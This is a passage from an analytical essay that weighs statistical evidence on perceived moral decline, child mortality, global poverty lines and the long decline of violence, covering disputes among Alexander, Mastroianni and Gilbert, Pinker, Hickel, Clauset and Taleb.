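The oldest series is also a poor one, because steady answers can hide a large change. It tracks the share of people who say they would be afraid to walk alone at night near their home. Alexander notes that this share was 34 percent in the 1960s and 37 percent recently, while the rate of violent crime rose to about two and a half times its earlier level. Many people had moved to safer suburbs, so they could feel as secure as before in a more violent country. The rise in crime doesn't show that morality fell, since crime also depends on policing and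 prisons, and Alexander points out that violent crime has declined since 1990.

His best statistical point concerns the claim that the year explained under 1 percent of the variance. One of the series from the 1970s asks whether most people can be trusted. The share who said yes fell from about 45 to about 30 percent over roughly fifty years, which most readers would call a big drop. But in Mastroianni and Gilbert's analysis, the year explained only 0.8 percent of the variance in the answers. Alexander suspected that this way of measuring a change makes it look small, but wasn't sure. The arithmetic proves him right. Suppose that the share falls in a straight line and that pollsters interview equally many people each year. The variance of a quantity spread evenly over a range is the square of the range divided by 12, and the variance of a yes-or-no answer is the share of yeses times the share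 of noes. So

variance due to the year = 0.15² / 12 = 0.001875

variance of all answers = 0.375 × 0.625 = 0.234375

R² = 0.001875 / 0.234375 = 0.008, or 0.8 percent

R² is the share of variance in people's answers that the year explains. It is tiny because each person can only say yes or no, so individual answers within a year vary far more than the averages do between years. R² is useful for judging how well the year predicts one person's answer, but it is a bad guide to whether a society has changed. On a question that splits people about evenly, even the reported average R² of 0.3 percent is compatible with a change of more than nine percentage points.

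Mastroianni and Gilbert also ran a Bayesian check, but it has the same problem. It treats any effect smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation as negligible. The standardised effect in the trust series is the square root of 0.008, or about 0.09, which is just under that limit. The check therefore classes a fall from 45 to 30 percent as negligible, so it can't establish that little has changed.

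It doesn't follow that people became less trustworthy. R² has no sign, so a low value can hide improvement as easily as decline, and the average doesn't show which was more common among the 107 questions. The trust question also asks for an opinion of other people, which the mechanisms above could distort. Someone who reads about more fraud may trust strangers less even though strangers behave as they always did. The rise in cooperation in experimental games, where players make actual choices, also suggests that behavior didn't worsen. A table showing how many percentage points each answer moved, and in which direction, would have been more informative than the share of variance.

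Another of Alexander's objections is weaker. He asks how the method could miss the improved treatment of gay people and African Americans if it can detect moral change at all. But in the questions he quotes, people compare the present with the past, and Mastroianni and Gilbert treat the answers as evidence of what people believe about change. Those answers are not a fair test of the questions about present behaviour.

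### Decline by whose standards?

Alexander's deepest objection, which would stand even if the data were perfect, is that people could correctly report a decline by the standards they grew up with. Someone born in 1940 might have been taught by their parents that morality meant going to church, waiting until marriage to have sex, working hard and avoiding drugs. By Alexander's figures, church membership in the United States fell from 75 to 50 percent between 1940 and 2020, the share of people who had sex before marriage rose from 20 to 75 percent, and marijuana use rose from 4 to 49 percent. Later generations did worse by the older standards partly because they were no longer trying to meet them. This person's grandchildren may one day report a similar decline by the standards of 2020.

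Mastroianni and Gilbert open by citing the Roman historian Livy, who lamented moral collapse two thousand years ago, as a sign that people always make this complaint. Alexander replies that Livy cared about ancestral rites, martial courage and chastity, and would be appalled by modern America, whatever polls showed about people letting strangers go first in a queue.

None of the questions on present behaviour that Alexander looked through concerned sex, marriage, drugs, patriotism or religion, largely because Mastroianni and Gilbert deliberately kept to values that a wide range of Americans share. In collecting the polls on perceived change, they also left out topics such as churchgoing, on which people differ. That is a sensible way to study kindness and honesty. But respondents to one of the polls they counted as evidence of an illusion were asked whether "the state of moral values in this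 country" is getting better or worse, and a churchgoer who answered "worse" may have been thinking of the omitted topics.

Alexander thinks inherited standards explain people's ratings of the years around their birth better than fading memories do, because people rated the time forty years before their birth slightly lower than the time twenty years before it. Someone who absorbed the values of their birth year should find earlier periods lacking too. The difference was only 0.09 points and not statistically significant, but it became significant when the researchers included the participants they had excluded. The two explanations are about equally well supported on this point.

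Other results are harder to explain by inherited standards alone. Mastroianni writes on his blog, Experimental History, that the results are the same when the question is about "kindness", "honesty" or "respect" instead of morality. People also saw a decline between 2014 and 2020, which is very little time for a society to abandon the values they grew up with. And although conservatives saw more decline than liberals in most of the surveys, liberals saw it too, and few of them can have been worried about chastity. Inherited standards may explain much of the gap between the two groups, but are unlikely to explain the decline that both report.

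### What people are wrong about

Mistaken beliefs about extreme poverty and child deaths are factual errors, whatever standards a person grew up with. Memory, widening definitions and the news may all contribute to them, but nobody has shown how much. Mastroianni and Gilbert tested their mechanism on ratings of kindness and honesty. It may not apply as well to beliefs about poverty abroad, because few people in rich countries have personal memories of such poverty that could fade.

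The belief that ordinary people have become much less kind and honest since 2000 is also a factual claim, and it is probably wrong. Reports of specific acts don't show the steep drop that people describe, and people who each date the decline from their own birth cannot all be right. But the evidence is considerably weaker than it is for poverty. It doesn't rule out a moderate decline, and it provides little information about the decades before 2000. Alexander thinks Mastroianni and Gilbert could probably show that people are mistaken about kindness and honesty, but that they tried to prove a much broader claim.

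A person who says society has declined because fewer people worship, marry young or serve their country may have all the facts right. Others can dispute the judgment, for example by asking how the old rules harmed women or gay people, but that is an argument about values. Figures on church membership would not change that person's mind, because they are the reason for the complaint.

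## What do the statistics on child deaths and poverty establish?

Child mortality is the strongest data series that defenders of progress have, because death is a definite event and nobody has to decide how much of it to count. According to *Child mortality fell to a record low. Then progress stalled* (Parrou and Kraus, 2026), more than two in five newborns died before the age of five in 1800, nearly one in four in 1950, and one in 27 in 2024. However, a boy born in Chad today is 39 times more likely to die before that age than one born in Norway.

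### Counting deaths that nobody registered

Most poor countries rely on surveys instead of death registration to count child deaths. Interviewers ask each woman when her children were born and at what age any of them died. They can't question women who have died, whose children may have been at greater risk than others, and some mothers leave out a baby who lived only a few hours. Surveys also don't cover the years after they are done, so a country's latest figure often comes from extending an older trend.

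New data can therefore change the estimates even for years long past. In a note to *Progress in reducing child deaths slows* (2026), UNICEF explains that each round adds new surveys, censuses and registration records, along with revised figures for population and births. Partly for this reason, the March 2026 estimates were slightly higher than the previous year's, although deaths were still declining. A reader comparing the two headline figures could have mistaken the revision for a rise in deaths. Figures on causes are less certain than the totals. UNICEF attributes more than 100,000 deaths in 2024 directly to severe malnutrition but thinks the true number is probably much larger, because records often miss malnutrition as an underlying cause and the figure excludes newborns.

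None of this casts doubt on the long-run decline in child mortality. The UN's rate for 1990 is two and a half times its rate for 2024. If mortality had not fallen, statisticians would have to be missing three of every five child deaths today after missing none in 1990, and nobody has suggested errors that large.

The UN estimates that 4.9 million children under five died in 2024, including 2.3 million newborns. That is less than half the number in 2000, but the pace of decline has slowed by more than 60 percent since 2015. A death rate falling by 4 percent a year would halve in 17 years. If that decline slowed by 60 percent, to 1.6 percent a year, halving would take 43 years.

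### Did child deaths rise in 2025?

The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research centre at the University of Washington, produces rival estimates of child deaths, which the Gates Foundation uses in its annual Goalkeepers report. Devex's *Child deaths rise in historic reversal, Gates Foundation reveals* (2025) reports IHME's estimate of 4.6 million child deaths in 2024 and its projection of 4.8 million for 2025, an increase of just over 200,000 in a year when development aid fell by more than a quarter. The Gates Foundation's *Three takeaways from the 2025 Goalkeepers Report* (2025) calls this the first rise in a generation.

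The UN and Gates Foundation estimates for 2024 differ by 300,000 deaths, which is more than the projected increase. Comparing the UN's 4.9 million for 2024 with the Gates Foundation's 4.8 million for 2025 would therefore misleadingly suggest a fall. The gap doesn't prove the projection wrong, because a method that is always 6 percent too low can still track changes correctly. But the error has to be the same in both years, and the 2025 figure was a forecast published before the year ended.

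By contrast, UN IGME's *Levels and trends in child mortality* (2026), from the inter-agency group that produces the UN estimates, projects that child deaths will keep falling. It puts the total at 27.3 million from 2025 through 2030, an average of 4.55 million a year, which is well below the 2024 level. The projection assumes that the current rate of decline continues, so it can't show what a sudden loss of funding would do.

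In October 2026, Parrou and Kraus were still using 2024 as their latest year, and it may take several more years of surveys to find out what happened in 2025. The surveys also need steady funding, as UNICEF notes, so the cuts that may be raising the death toll could make those deaths harder to count.

### How the World Bank decides who is poor

Calculating a poverty rate requires everything that calculating a death rate requires, plus a decision about how little a person must have to count as poor. *$3 a day* (2025), from Our World in Data, describes the World Bank's procedure. The Bank starts with household surveys, which measure consumption in most poor countries and income in rich ones. It then uses large price comparisons, made every few years, to convert these amounts from local currency into international dollars. An international dollar is a hypothetical currency unit that buys in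 any country what one US dollar buys in the United States.

Countries run their surveys in different years, and some go several years without one. To estimate poverty in every country for the same year, the World Bank raises or lowers everyone's income in a country by the growth rate in its national accounts. This assumes that rich and poor people's incomes grow at the same rate. If the incomes of the rich grew faster, the estimate would understate poverty until a new survey corrected it.

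The Bank bases its threshold on how low-income countries define poverty themselves. Ethiopia officially counted 23.5 percent of its people as poor in 2015. In the Bank's data, the same share of Ethiopians consumed $2.59 a day or less, so the Bank treated $2.59 as the Ethiopian line. It did the same for 22 other low-income countries, then rounded the median, $3.04, to $3.00. The international poverty line therefore reflects what governments of poor countries typically regard as poor, not a scientific finding about how much a person needs to survive.

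The Bank replaced its $2.15 line with this one in June 2025, and its count of the extremely poor rose by 125 million, although nobody had become poorer. Our World in Data separates the causes of the increase by working out how many people would have been below the old line if the Bank had adjusted it only for inflation.

| Poverty line | Income and price data | Extremely poor in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
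| $2.15, in 2017 prices | Old | 692 million |
| $2.38, the same line in 2021 prices | New | about 540 million |
| $3.00, in 2021 prices | New | 817 million |

The new data alone would have cut the count by about 150 million, mainly because a better survey in India recorded higher consumption than the old one, and because new price comparisons showed lower living costs in poor countries. The higher line then added nearly 280 million. Better surveys also explain most of that increase. Several low-income countries had recorded higher consumption than in earlier surveys and raised their national lines to match.

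The revision would create a false trend only if someone compared a figure published before June 2025 with one published later. The Bank also applies the new line to earlier years, and by that line about 2.3 billion people were extremely poor in 1990. It continues to make smaller revisions. In its September update, the World Bank (2026) lowered its estimate for 2024 from 847 million to 824 million, or from 10.4 to 10.1 percent of the world's people. It projects 9.8 percent for 2026, so the correction was as large as the decline it expects over two years.

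### The quarrel over a graph

Most of the public argument has concerned a graph that goes back to 1820 and shows the share of people living on less than $1.90 a day, an earlier version of the international poverty line, falling from around 90 percent to around 10. Max Roser drew it from earlier work by economists, Pinker featured a version in *Enlightenment Now*, and Bill Gates tweeted it in early 2019. The anthropologist Jason Hickel attacked it in The Guardian, and two days later the blog Why Evolution Is True published Pinker's reply in *Is the world really getting poorer?* (2019). Pinker called Hickel's picture of the past "a romantic fairy tale, devoid of citations or evidence". Hickel supplied citations and a much fuller argument in *A Letter to Steven Pinker (and Bill Gates, for that matter)* (2019).

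His doubts about the early data are well founded. Our World in Data's *Share of population living in extreme poverty* (2025) uses household surveys only after 1981. Before that it relies on reconstructions of GDP per person and of inequality. GDP mostly counts what people buy and sell. If a landowner fences off the common land where a family gathers firewood and grazes a cow, the family has to work for wages and buy fuel and milk. GDP goes up, although the family may be colder and hungrier than before.

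*Capitalism and extreme poverty* (Sullivan and Hickel, 2023) describes cases in which income and welfare seem to have moved in opposite directions. In India, GDP per person rose by 27 percent between 1870 and 1921, while famines killed tens of millions and life expectancy fell by a fifth. In the Philippines, under Spanish and then American rule, GDP per person rose by more than 15 percent between 1820 and 1902, yet parish records show that mortality increased.

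The economist Branko Milanovic, who uses the same historical data in his own work, agreed with Hickel on this point in *Global poverty over the long-term* (2019). He thought the decline in poverty was probably overestimated for the period when people were losing their rights to land and water. He also described how little anyone knows about 19th-century incomes. Almost all the figures on their distribution come from a 2002 paper by François Bourguignon and Christian Morrisson, who divided the world into 33 regions and had to assume, for example, that 37 African countries shared one distribution. Two later papers, one of them by Milanovic, confirmed their results but added very few sources.

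In *A response to that Vox article about the global poverty debate*, Hickel quotes Roser's partial answer that Africa had only 8 percent of the world's people at the time, so even if every African had been a billionaire, the global poverty rate would have been at most eight points lower. The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't help with Asia, where most people lived and where Bourguignon and Morrisson also had to use one distribution for 45 countries. *The Fight against Global Poverty*, a book chapter that uses both kinds of data, defends the reconstructions by arguing that thirty or even fifty years is too short a period to show where the world has come from. That is a good reason to want the reconstructions, but it doesn't make them more reliable.

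Other methods give very different starting points. The economic historian Michail Moatsos, who compares incomes with the cost of basic goods, estimates that 72 percent of the world was extremely poor in 1820. Robert Allen, using old price records and tables of incomes by social class, puts extreme poverty at 5 to 10 percent in England in 1688 and at 23 percent in India in 1810. But his Indian figure comes from surveys in Bihar, which Sullivan and Hickel warn may not have been typical. By Allen's measure, even enslaved people in the United States lived just above the line, because it covers food, fuel and shelter but not freedom.

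Sullivan and Hickel try to avoid GDP altogether by looking at heights, death rates and the wages of unskilled labourers in towns. They express wages as a ratio:

welfare ratio = (daily wage × 250 working days) / yearly cost of basic goods for a family of four

A ratio above 1 means that a family could afford the basics. The paper finds that labourers in all five regions studied usually earned enough, except in times of famine, war or dispossession, and concludes that 90 percent of humanity is unlikely to have been extremely poor before the 19th century. This is reasonable evidence against the top left corner of Roser's graph. It is weaker evidence about humanity as a whole, because most people were farmers, and nobody knows whether labourers could find 250 days of work a year. The abstract says that the rise of capitalism "caused" a dramatic deterioration in welfare, but the data can show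 only that the two coincided, which is all the introduction claims.

The two sides agree on more than their tone suggests. Sullivan and Hickel date the start of improvement to the 1880s in northwestern Europe and the middle of the 20th century elsewhere, although they think that parts of Latin America, Africa and South Asia have still not recovered from earlier losses. The World Bank's own estimate for the later period, in Mahler's *Extreme Poverty* (2026), is that the share of people living below $3 a day fell from around 60 percent in 1950 to 10 percent today. Mahler acknowledges that the figures for the early decades depend on strong assumptions about how far growth reached the poor. A large decline since 1950 is therefore likely, but estimates of the poverty rate in 1820 are little better than guesses.

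Besides questioning the data, Hickel objects that a graph of falling poverty turns the history of colonial rule into "a happy story of progress". He cites the deaths of 10 million people in the Congo and 30 million in Indian famines. Milanovic agrees that the omission is serious and adds that when famine kills people who produced almost nothing, average income among the survivors rises, so mass death can look like economic improvement. But he points out that while counting these deaths would make industrialisation look worse compared with what came before, it would also make the present look better compared with the age of empire, because famines on that scale are now much rarer.

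Milanovic concluded that Hickel had raised four legitimate issues, including the choice of the $1.90 line. He called the work behind the graph "absolutely crucial and indispensable" and blamed Pinker and Gates for promoting it with too little regard for its caveats.

### How low is too low?

Hickel considers a poverty line of $1.90 a day far too low to be meaningful. At the time, about 700 million people lived below it, while the UN's food agency counted 815 million who did not get enough calories for even minimal activity. He asks how there can be fewer poor people than hungry ones. Different methods could explain some of the gap, but it does show that living above the line doesn't guarantee having enough to eat. He prefers a line of $7.40 a day, one researcher's estimate of what people need for a normal life expectancy.

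Pinker replied that the choice of poverty line is "irrelevant" because the entire distribution of incomes has shifted and the trend is the same wherever the line is set. Charles Kenny had already checked this in *Really, Global Poverty Is Falling. Honest* (Center for Global Development, 2017). His figures for the two higher lines cover only developing countries.

| Daily line | Share below it in 1990 | Share below it in 2013 | Relative fall |
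|---|---|---|---|
| $1.90 | 35% | 11% | 69% |
| $7.40 | 87% | 68% | 22% |
| $10.00 | 92% | 77% | 16% |

Pinker was right only about the direction of the trend. Someone whose income rises from $1.50 to $3 a day crosses the lowest poverty line but none of the others. A high line therefore misses gains among the very poor, while a low line doesn't show how poor they still are. Roser told Vox that he, too, thought higher lines were important. In *A Response to Max Roser* (Resilience, 2019), Hickel accepts that $1.90 is an "extreme" threshold and argues that this is why nobody should use it to inform the public.

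Crónica Viva's *Banco Mundial* (2026), a Peruvian account of the World Bank's flagship report for 2026, says that the share of people living on less than $3 a day has not changed since 2019, while poverty at $4.20 and $8.30 has kept falling at its earlier pace. Anyone who looked only at a line near Hickel's would now conclude that all was going well. Roser has long defended a very low line for this reason, since without one people could not see whether growth was reaching the poorest. The figures also refute the idea that the trend is the same at every poverty line.

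### More poor people, or a smaller share?

By Hickel's own figures, the share of humanity living on less than $7.40 a day fell from 71 percent in 1981 to 58 percent in 2013. But the number of people below that line rose from 3.2 to 4.2 billion because the world's population grew so much. He mistakenly describes this as a dramatic worsening of the "poverty rate", which fell. At $3 a day, both the share and the number have fallen steeply since 1990.

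According to Kenny, the number of poor people has risen mainly because they live longer and more of their children survive. Suppose that 50 of a village's 100 people are poor. Thirty years later the village has 200 people, 80 of them poor, and nobody's income has fallen. The share of people who are poor has dropped from 50 to 40 percent, while their number has risen by 30. Kenny thinks only someone who wished there were fewer people could regard this as bad news.

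Hickel rejects that reasoning because it treats poverty as the normal condition into which people are born. He argues that in a world rich enough to end poverty, each additional poor person is an injustice, whatever share of the population is poor. He would also judge poverty against humanity's capacity to end it, and by that standard the world is doing worse than ever. This part of the dispute is about values, since Kenny and Hickel can accept the same table and still disagree about whether progress means better chances for each person or fewer people in need, and about whether what the world could have done should count.

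They also disagree about who deserves the credit, which no poverty series can show. Hickel reads Pinker as crediting free markets, and argues that the largest gains came from East Asian governments that protected and directed their industries. It is at least clear where the gains occurred. The World Bank's *Five facts about extreme poverty in the world in long time horizon* shows the number of extremely poor people in China falling from a billion in 1990 to almost none by 2015, and calls progress outside China and India "much more modest". Any doubt about the Chinese figures therefore applies to the global trend as well.

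### The price of food in China

That doubt is central to the most serious challenge to the World Bank's numbers. On a London School of Economics blog, Hickel, Moatsos and Sullivan compare the Bank's older series with one based on a basic needs poverty line. To set that line, researchers find the cheapest combination of local foods in each country and year that provides 2,100 calories a day with enough protein, fat and vitamins. They add the cost of some clothing, housing, fuel and lighting, and count anyone who could not afford the total as poor.

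By the World Bank's line of $1.90 a day, extreme poverty fell from 43 percent of humanity in 1981 to less than 10 percent. By the basic needs line, it fell by less than six percentage points between 1980 and 2011, to about 17 percent. That rate rose in the 1990s before falling again, and the number of poor people grew from 1.01 billion in 1980 to 1.20 billion in 2011.

The two can diverge because the Bank adjusts incomes for prices across the whole economy, whereas very poor people spend most of their money on food. Suppose someone earns 10 coins a day when basic goods cost 8. Some years later they earn 20 coins, prices in general have risen by half, and basic goods cost 24. Their adjusted income has risen by a third, but they can no longer afford basic goods.

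| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 10 | 20 |
| Income adjusted for general prices | 10 | 13.3 |
| Income as a share of the cost of basic goods | 125% | 83% |

By the general price index this person has become a third richer, but they can no longer afford the basics.

Sullivan and Hickel believe that something like this happened in China. By the $1.90 line, poverty there fell from 66 percent in 1990 to 19 percent in 2005, but by the basic needs line it rose from 0.2 to 24 percent, with a peak of 68 percent in 1995, as the state dismantled the system that had kept food cheap. Moatsos, whose data they use, had questioned the 1990 basic needs figure because shops may not have had goods to sell at the official prices. Sullivan and Hickel reply that an extensive literature shows socialist China generally did deliver food and health care to its people.

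China had about a fifth of the world's people in 1990, so every ten points added to its poverty rate would add about two to the global rate. The basic needs series gives a global rate of 21.2 percent for that year. If half of China's people had been unable to get the basics, the global rate would have been about 31 percent, and the decline to 2011 would have been 14 points instead of four. China's system may well have worked better than the $1.90 line suggests. But a rate of 0.2 percent, one of the lowest in the world, is right only if nearly everyone could actually buy at official prices. The rise to 68 percent within five years looks more like a change in what those prices meant than a change of that size in what people ate.

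The two headline figures also differ partly because they have different end dates, and the basic needs comparison stops in 2011. Moatsos's estimate for 2015 is 12 percent, which would mean a fall of more than two-fifths since 1990. Hickel and colleagues distrust this estimate because it relies on the assumption that food prices rose in line with other prices after 2008. They suggest that poverty has probably improved little since 2011, because the share of people with moderate or severe food insecurity rose from 23 percent in 2014 to 30 percent in 2020. However, these surveys measure food insecurity rather than basic needs poverty, and 2020 was the first year of the pandemic.

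Pinker argued that gains in longevity, child survival and literacy corroborate the fall in poverty. Hickel objected that nobody can make an argument about poverty "by pointing to something else entirely". He has a point, since vaccines can save children whose parents are no better off. Yet he later used food insecurity, heights and death rates in much the same way. Both can legitimately use such evidence if they are careful, but it supports claims about the direction of a trend much better than claims about its size.

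The basic needs line is conceptually the better measure of whether people can afford to eat. Our World in Data's *Share of population living in extreme poverty* reports that the commission on global poverty headed by the economist Tony Atkinson recommended it to the World Bank as a complement to the Bank's existing method. The Bank's line is based on much better and more recent data. By both measures, a smaller share of humanity lived in extreme poverty in 2011 than in 1990, so the popular belief that the share had almost doubled is wrong. But only the Bank's line supports the claim that the fall was one of the great achievements of the age.

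### The end of the decline

In Our World in Data's *The end of progress against extreme poverty?* (2025), Roser warned that the decline in extreme poverty was about to stop. He had given the UN a similar warning in 2018. On the projections he used, the number of extremely poor people would fall from 831 million in 2025 to 793 million in 2030 and then start to rise. In the 1990s, most of the world's poorest people lived in countries such as China, India and Indonesia, whose economies then grew fast. Most now live in economies that hardly grow at all. Madagascar's GDP per person is about what it was in 1950, and its average income is below the poverty line, so everyone there would be extremely poor even if income were shared equally.

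Population growth makes this worse. Mahler reports that populations are growing by nearly 2.5 percent a year in countries where more than a tenth of people are extremely poor, and by 0.5 percent elsewhere. The global poverty rate can therefore rise even if the rate falls in every country. Suppose 20 of every 100 people live in the poorer countries, where the poverty rate is 40 percent, and the other 80 live where it is 2 percent. The global rate is 9.6 percent. After 25 years at those growth rates, the poorer countries have 37 people and the others have 91. If the poverty rate falls to 35 percent in the poorer countries and 1 percent in the others, the global rate still rises to 10.9 percent.

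More than half of the world's extremely poor people live in countries where poverty has increased over the past ten years. If countries stay on their present paths, Mahler expects the global extreme poverty rate to reach about 15 percent by 2050, which would mean over 600 million more people in extreme poverty. The World Bank's flagship report has a gloomier near-term forecast than Roser's. According to Crónica Viva, it projects that both the rate and the number of people in extreme poverty will be higher in 2030 than they are now if economies grow only as fast as they did from 2015 to 2024.

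Another of the Bank's signs of trouble is slow consumption growth among the extremely poor, but this is less convincing than it looks. The World Bank's *The extreme poor are being left behind in a growing world*, from November 2026, reports that average consumption has risen by about 70 percent worldwide since 1990 but by only 10 percent among the extremely poor, whose average has fallen over the past decade. Anyone who rises above $3 a day leaves this group, however, which lowers its average. If three people live on $1.00, $2.00 and $2.90 a day and each gains 10 percent, the third is no longer extremely poor, and the group's average falls from $1.97 to $1.65 although everyone is better off. The Bank's figures for growth at each level of the income distribution avoid this problem. They show almost no growth among the poorest people in sub-Saharan Africa between 2019 and 2025, and declining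 consumption among the poorest in the region from North Africa to Pakistan.

Measures that don't depend on a dollar line also show a change. The Straits Times' *Global poverty index rises for first time since its 2010 creation* (2026) reports that 1.2 billion people are now in acute poverty, according to a UN index of deprivations in health, schooling and living conditions. *The World Is Developing at Its Slowest Pace in 75 Years*, by Mahler, Serajuddin and colleagues, bases the conclusion in its title on six indicators of development.

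Optimists who learned from Roser's charts that poverty falls year after year, and assumed it would keep falling, would be wrong about the present. The evidence against that assumption comes from the same surveys and largely from the same people. Roser insists that the projections only describe where current trends lead, and the range of possible outcomes is wide. The World Bank calculates that if every country could reduce poverty as fast as South Korea once did, just 1.2 percent of the world's people would be extremely poor in 2050.

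## Do the statistics show that violence has declined?

Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that violence of almost every kind has declined over the long run. In *Fooled by Belligerence*, a reply from about 2012 to the former trader and essayist Nassim Taleb, he stressed that six chapters of the book describe different declines, though critics often treat them as a single claim. The chapters cover tribal raiding, murder, cruel practices such as slavery, wars between great powers or developed states, civil war and terrorism since the Cold War, and smaller-scale violence such as lynching and wife-beating. These follow very different statistical patterns, so evidence for one decline is of little use in judging another.

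The evidence for a decline is much stronger for homicide than for war. Historians working from court and coroners' records estimate that western Europe had tens of homicides per 100,000 people a year in the late Middle Ages, and it has about one today. The old records are patchy, but the fall is too large for gaps in them to explain. Chance can't explain it either, because murderers mostly kill one person at a time. Suppose a country has 400 murders a year, each independent of the others. Chance will typically move the yearly total by about the square root of 400, which is 20, or 5 percent. If the total drops to 200 and stays there, something must have changed. The evidence for a decline in war is weaker because a single war can reverse it by killing more people than all the wars of the previous century.

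The evidence for Pinker's comparison with prehistory is weaker. *Challenging Steven Pinker's Better Angels View of Human Nature* (Godfrey, 2019) quotes his conclusion that modern Western countries, even in their most war-torn centuries, had no more than about a quarter of the average death rate of societies without a state. Figures for those societies come from scattered excavations and studies of a few peoples, and critics doubt that these are typical. Small groups also produce extreme rates, since one death in a band of 100 people is equivalent to 1,000 per 100,000. Some anthropologists argue that the share of people who die in war falls as populations grow, even if people are just as violent.

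### Why a long quiet period can be luck

The historian John Lewis Gaddis coined the term "long peace" for the decades after 1945, when the United States and the Soviet Union never went to war with each other despite many provocations. Others use it for the scarcity of large wars between states in general. Few people deny that such wars have been scarce. The dispute is over whether the world has become less prone to them or has just been lucky.

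An apparent decline in war could plausibly be luck, because the sizes of wars have a heavy-tailed distribution, in which rare, enormous events account for much of the total. Half of all wars between states since 1823 caused fewer than about 7,900 battle deaths, while the Second World War caused 16.6 million. In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019), the computer scientist Aaron Clauset imagines that American heights followed this kind of distribution but kept their real average. About 180 million people would be 17 centimetres tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Anyone walking along a line of them would pass long runs of tiny people and could easily conclude that there were no more giants.

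Lewis Fry Richardson, an English physicist and pacifist, discovered the pattern in the 1940s. He proposed that war sizes follow a power law and that a new war is equally likely to start in any year. In a power law, the probability of a war with *x* deaths is proportional to *x* raised to a negative exponent. Clauset estimates this exponent at 1.53 for wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths. The share of those wars that are larger than *x* then falls more slowly, with an exponent of 0.53:

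share of wars larger than *x* = (*x* / 7,061)^−0.53

A war ten times as deadly is therefore only about 3.4 times as rare. The formula gives a probability of 0.016 that a war above the threshold is at least as deadly as the Second World War. There were 51 wars above the threshold, so the expected number that deadly is 51 × 0.016, or about 0.8, and the one that occurred fits the curve.

### Would an unchanged world have produced the long peace?

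Clauset tested whether the long peace could have arisen without any change in the underlying risk of war. The test used data from the Correlates of War project, which lists 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths. Clauset counted a war as large if it was in the top quarter by size (at least 26,625 battle deaths).

| Period | Large wars | Average interval |
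|---|---|---|
| 1823–1939 | 19 | 6.2 years |
| 1914–1939 (part of the above) | 10 | 2.7 years |
| 1940–2003 | 5 | 12.8 years |

He then simulated many alternative histories. Each kept the real starting dates of the 95 wars but gave every war a size drawn at random from the historical sizes, so that the risk of a large war was the same throughout. In 62 percent of these histories, at least 64 years passed with no more than five large wars. A peace like the one since 1940 would therefore be common even if the risk of large wars had not changed. A cluster as violent as the one from 1914 to 1939 appeared in 11 percent of the histories.

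The 62 percent is the chance that such a quiet stretch would occur anywhere in the 181 years. The chance that it would occur in the last 64 is lower. If the 24 large wars had fallen at random over the whole period, each would have had a 64/181 chance of starting in those final years. The chance of five or fewer doing so is

Σ C(24, k) × (64/181)^k × (117/181)^(24−k), for k from 0 to 5, ≈ 0.10

where C(24, k) is the number of ways to choose k wars out of 24. Ten percent is still above the conventional 5 percent threshold for statistical significance, but it makes the long peace look much less ordinary. Clauset's figure is the right one for people who noticed the quiet first and looked for explanations later. The lower figure is fairer to those who already had a reason to expect a change after the Second World War, such as nuclear weapons.

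Clauset also calculated how long the pattern would have to continue before it could be statistically distinguished from chance. With one large war every 12.8 years, it would take about a century from 2003. Even with no large wars, it would take only a few decades less.

The test could easily miss a real improvement because so few wars are large, and Clauset concludes only that any change cannot have been dramatic. He calls the apparent stability a "profound mystery", given how much populations, weapons and the number of states have changed. One possible explanation is that Europe became more peaceful while wars became more common in Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia. If the risk is constant, the chance of a war at least as deadly as the Second World War is 43 percent in any hundred years.

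### Taleb's objection and Pinker's reply

Taleb and the statistician Pasquale Cirillo also found no trend in a much longer but less reliable record. Their paper, *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015), covers 565 conflicts from the past two thousand years, each with more than 3,000 deaths. They argue that the average of past wars understates the true average, because the record probably doesn't contain the worst war that could happen. To estimate the gap, they used the fact that no war can kill more people than are alive. They transformed the figures so that this upper limit became infinite, applied standard methods for extreme events, and converted the results back. They estimated that the true average is at least one and a half times the recorded one.

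Their simpler argument is about waiting times. Cirillo and Taleb, in *The Decline of Violent Conflicts*, report that conflicts with at least 20 million deaths occurred 252 years apart on average, or 73 years apart if they scaled past deaths up to today's population. If such conflicts strike at random, the chance of waiting at least 70 years for the next one is

e^(−70/252) ≈ 0.76 with actual deaths

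e^(−70/73) ≈ 0.38 with scaled deaths

Seventy years without such a conflict would therefore be weak evidence of change by either measure. Cirillo and Taleb recall that in 1858, after nearly forty years of peace, the historian Henry Thomas Buckle declared that war was steadily declining. In their summary, they call the theory of a long peace "statistically invalid", but their evidence supports only their later verdict, "we cannot say".

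Pinker had answered an earlier version of this criticism by saying that the long peace is a fact about the past, not a forecast. *Better Angels* discussed heavy tails at length and repeatedly denied that a catastrophic war had become impossible. Pinker thought wars might have become less likely while the worst possible war had become more destructive, in which case it is meaningless to ask whether the world is "safer" overall. Cirillo and Taleb call it incoherent to say that violence has dropped but the risk of extreme events may not have, because those events largely determine the average.

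An invented example shows how both sides can be right. Suppose ordinary wars kill 100,000 people a year, and each year also brings a 1 percent chance of a war that kills 100 million. The long-run average is 1.1 million deaths a year. But the chance of seventy years without such a war is about even (0.99⁷⁰ ≈ 0.49), and recorded deaths in those years would be only 100,000 a year. If ordinary wars then become half as deadly, recorded deaths fall by 50 percent but the long-run average falls by less than 5 percent. Pinker would be right about what had happened, and Cirillo and Taleb would be right that it was weak evidence of what to expect. The charity evaluator GiveWell likewise thinks that everyday life has become more peaceful while the worst possible catastrophe, which need not be a war, has become larger.

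Another reason Pinker doubted that the long peace was luck was that much else had changed with it. Developed countries had cut conscription and spent a smaller share of their income on their armed forces, and territorial conquest had "all but vanished". This evidence is relevant, and a count of wars leaves it out, but some of it has weakened. Pinker listed a Russian invasion of Europe among the wars that had become less likely, and Russia launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

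### Analyses that find a change

Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020) found a change in the same 95 wars that Clauset used. In *Statistical sightings of better angels*, they looked for the year that best divides the series into two periods with different distributions of war sizes, and 1950 was the most likely. According to *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (2026), which builds on this result, the median war was smaller after the change and the tail of the distribution was less heavy. The date is uncertain. Hjort told Apollon, the University of Oslo's research magazine, that the change could also have come in 1945 or at the end of the Vietnam War.

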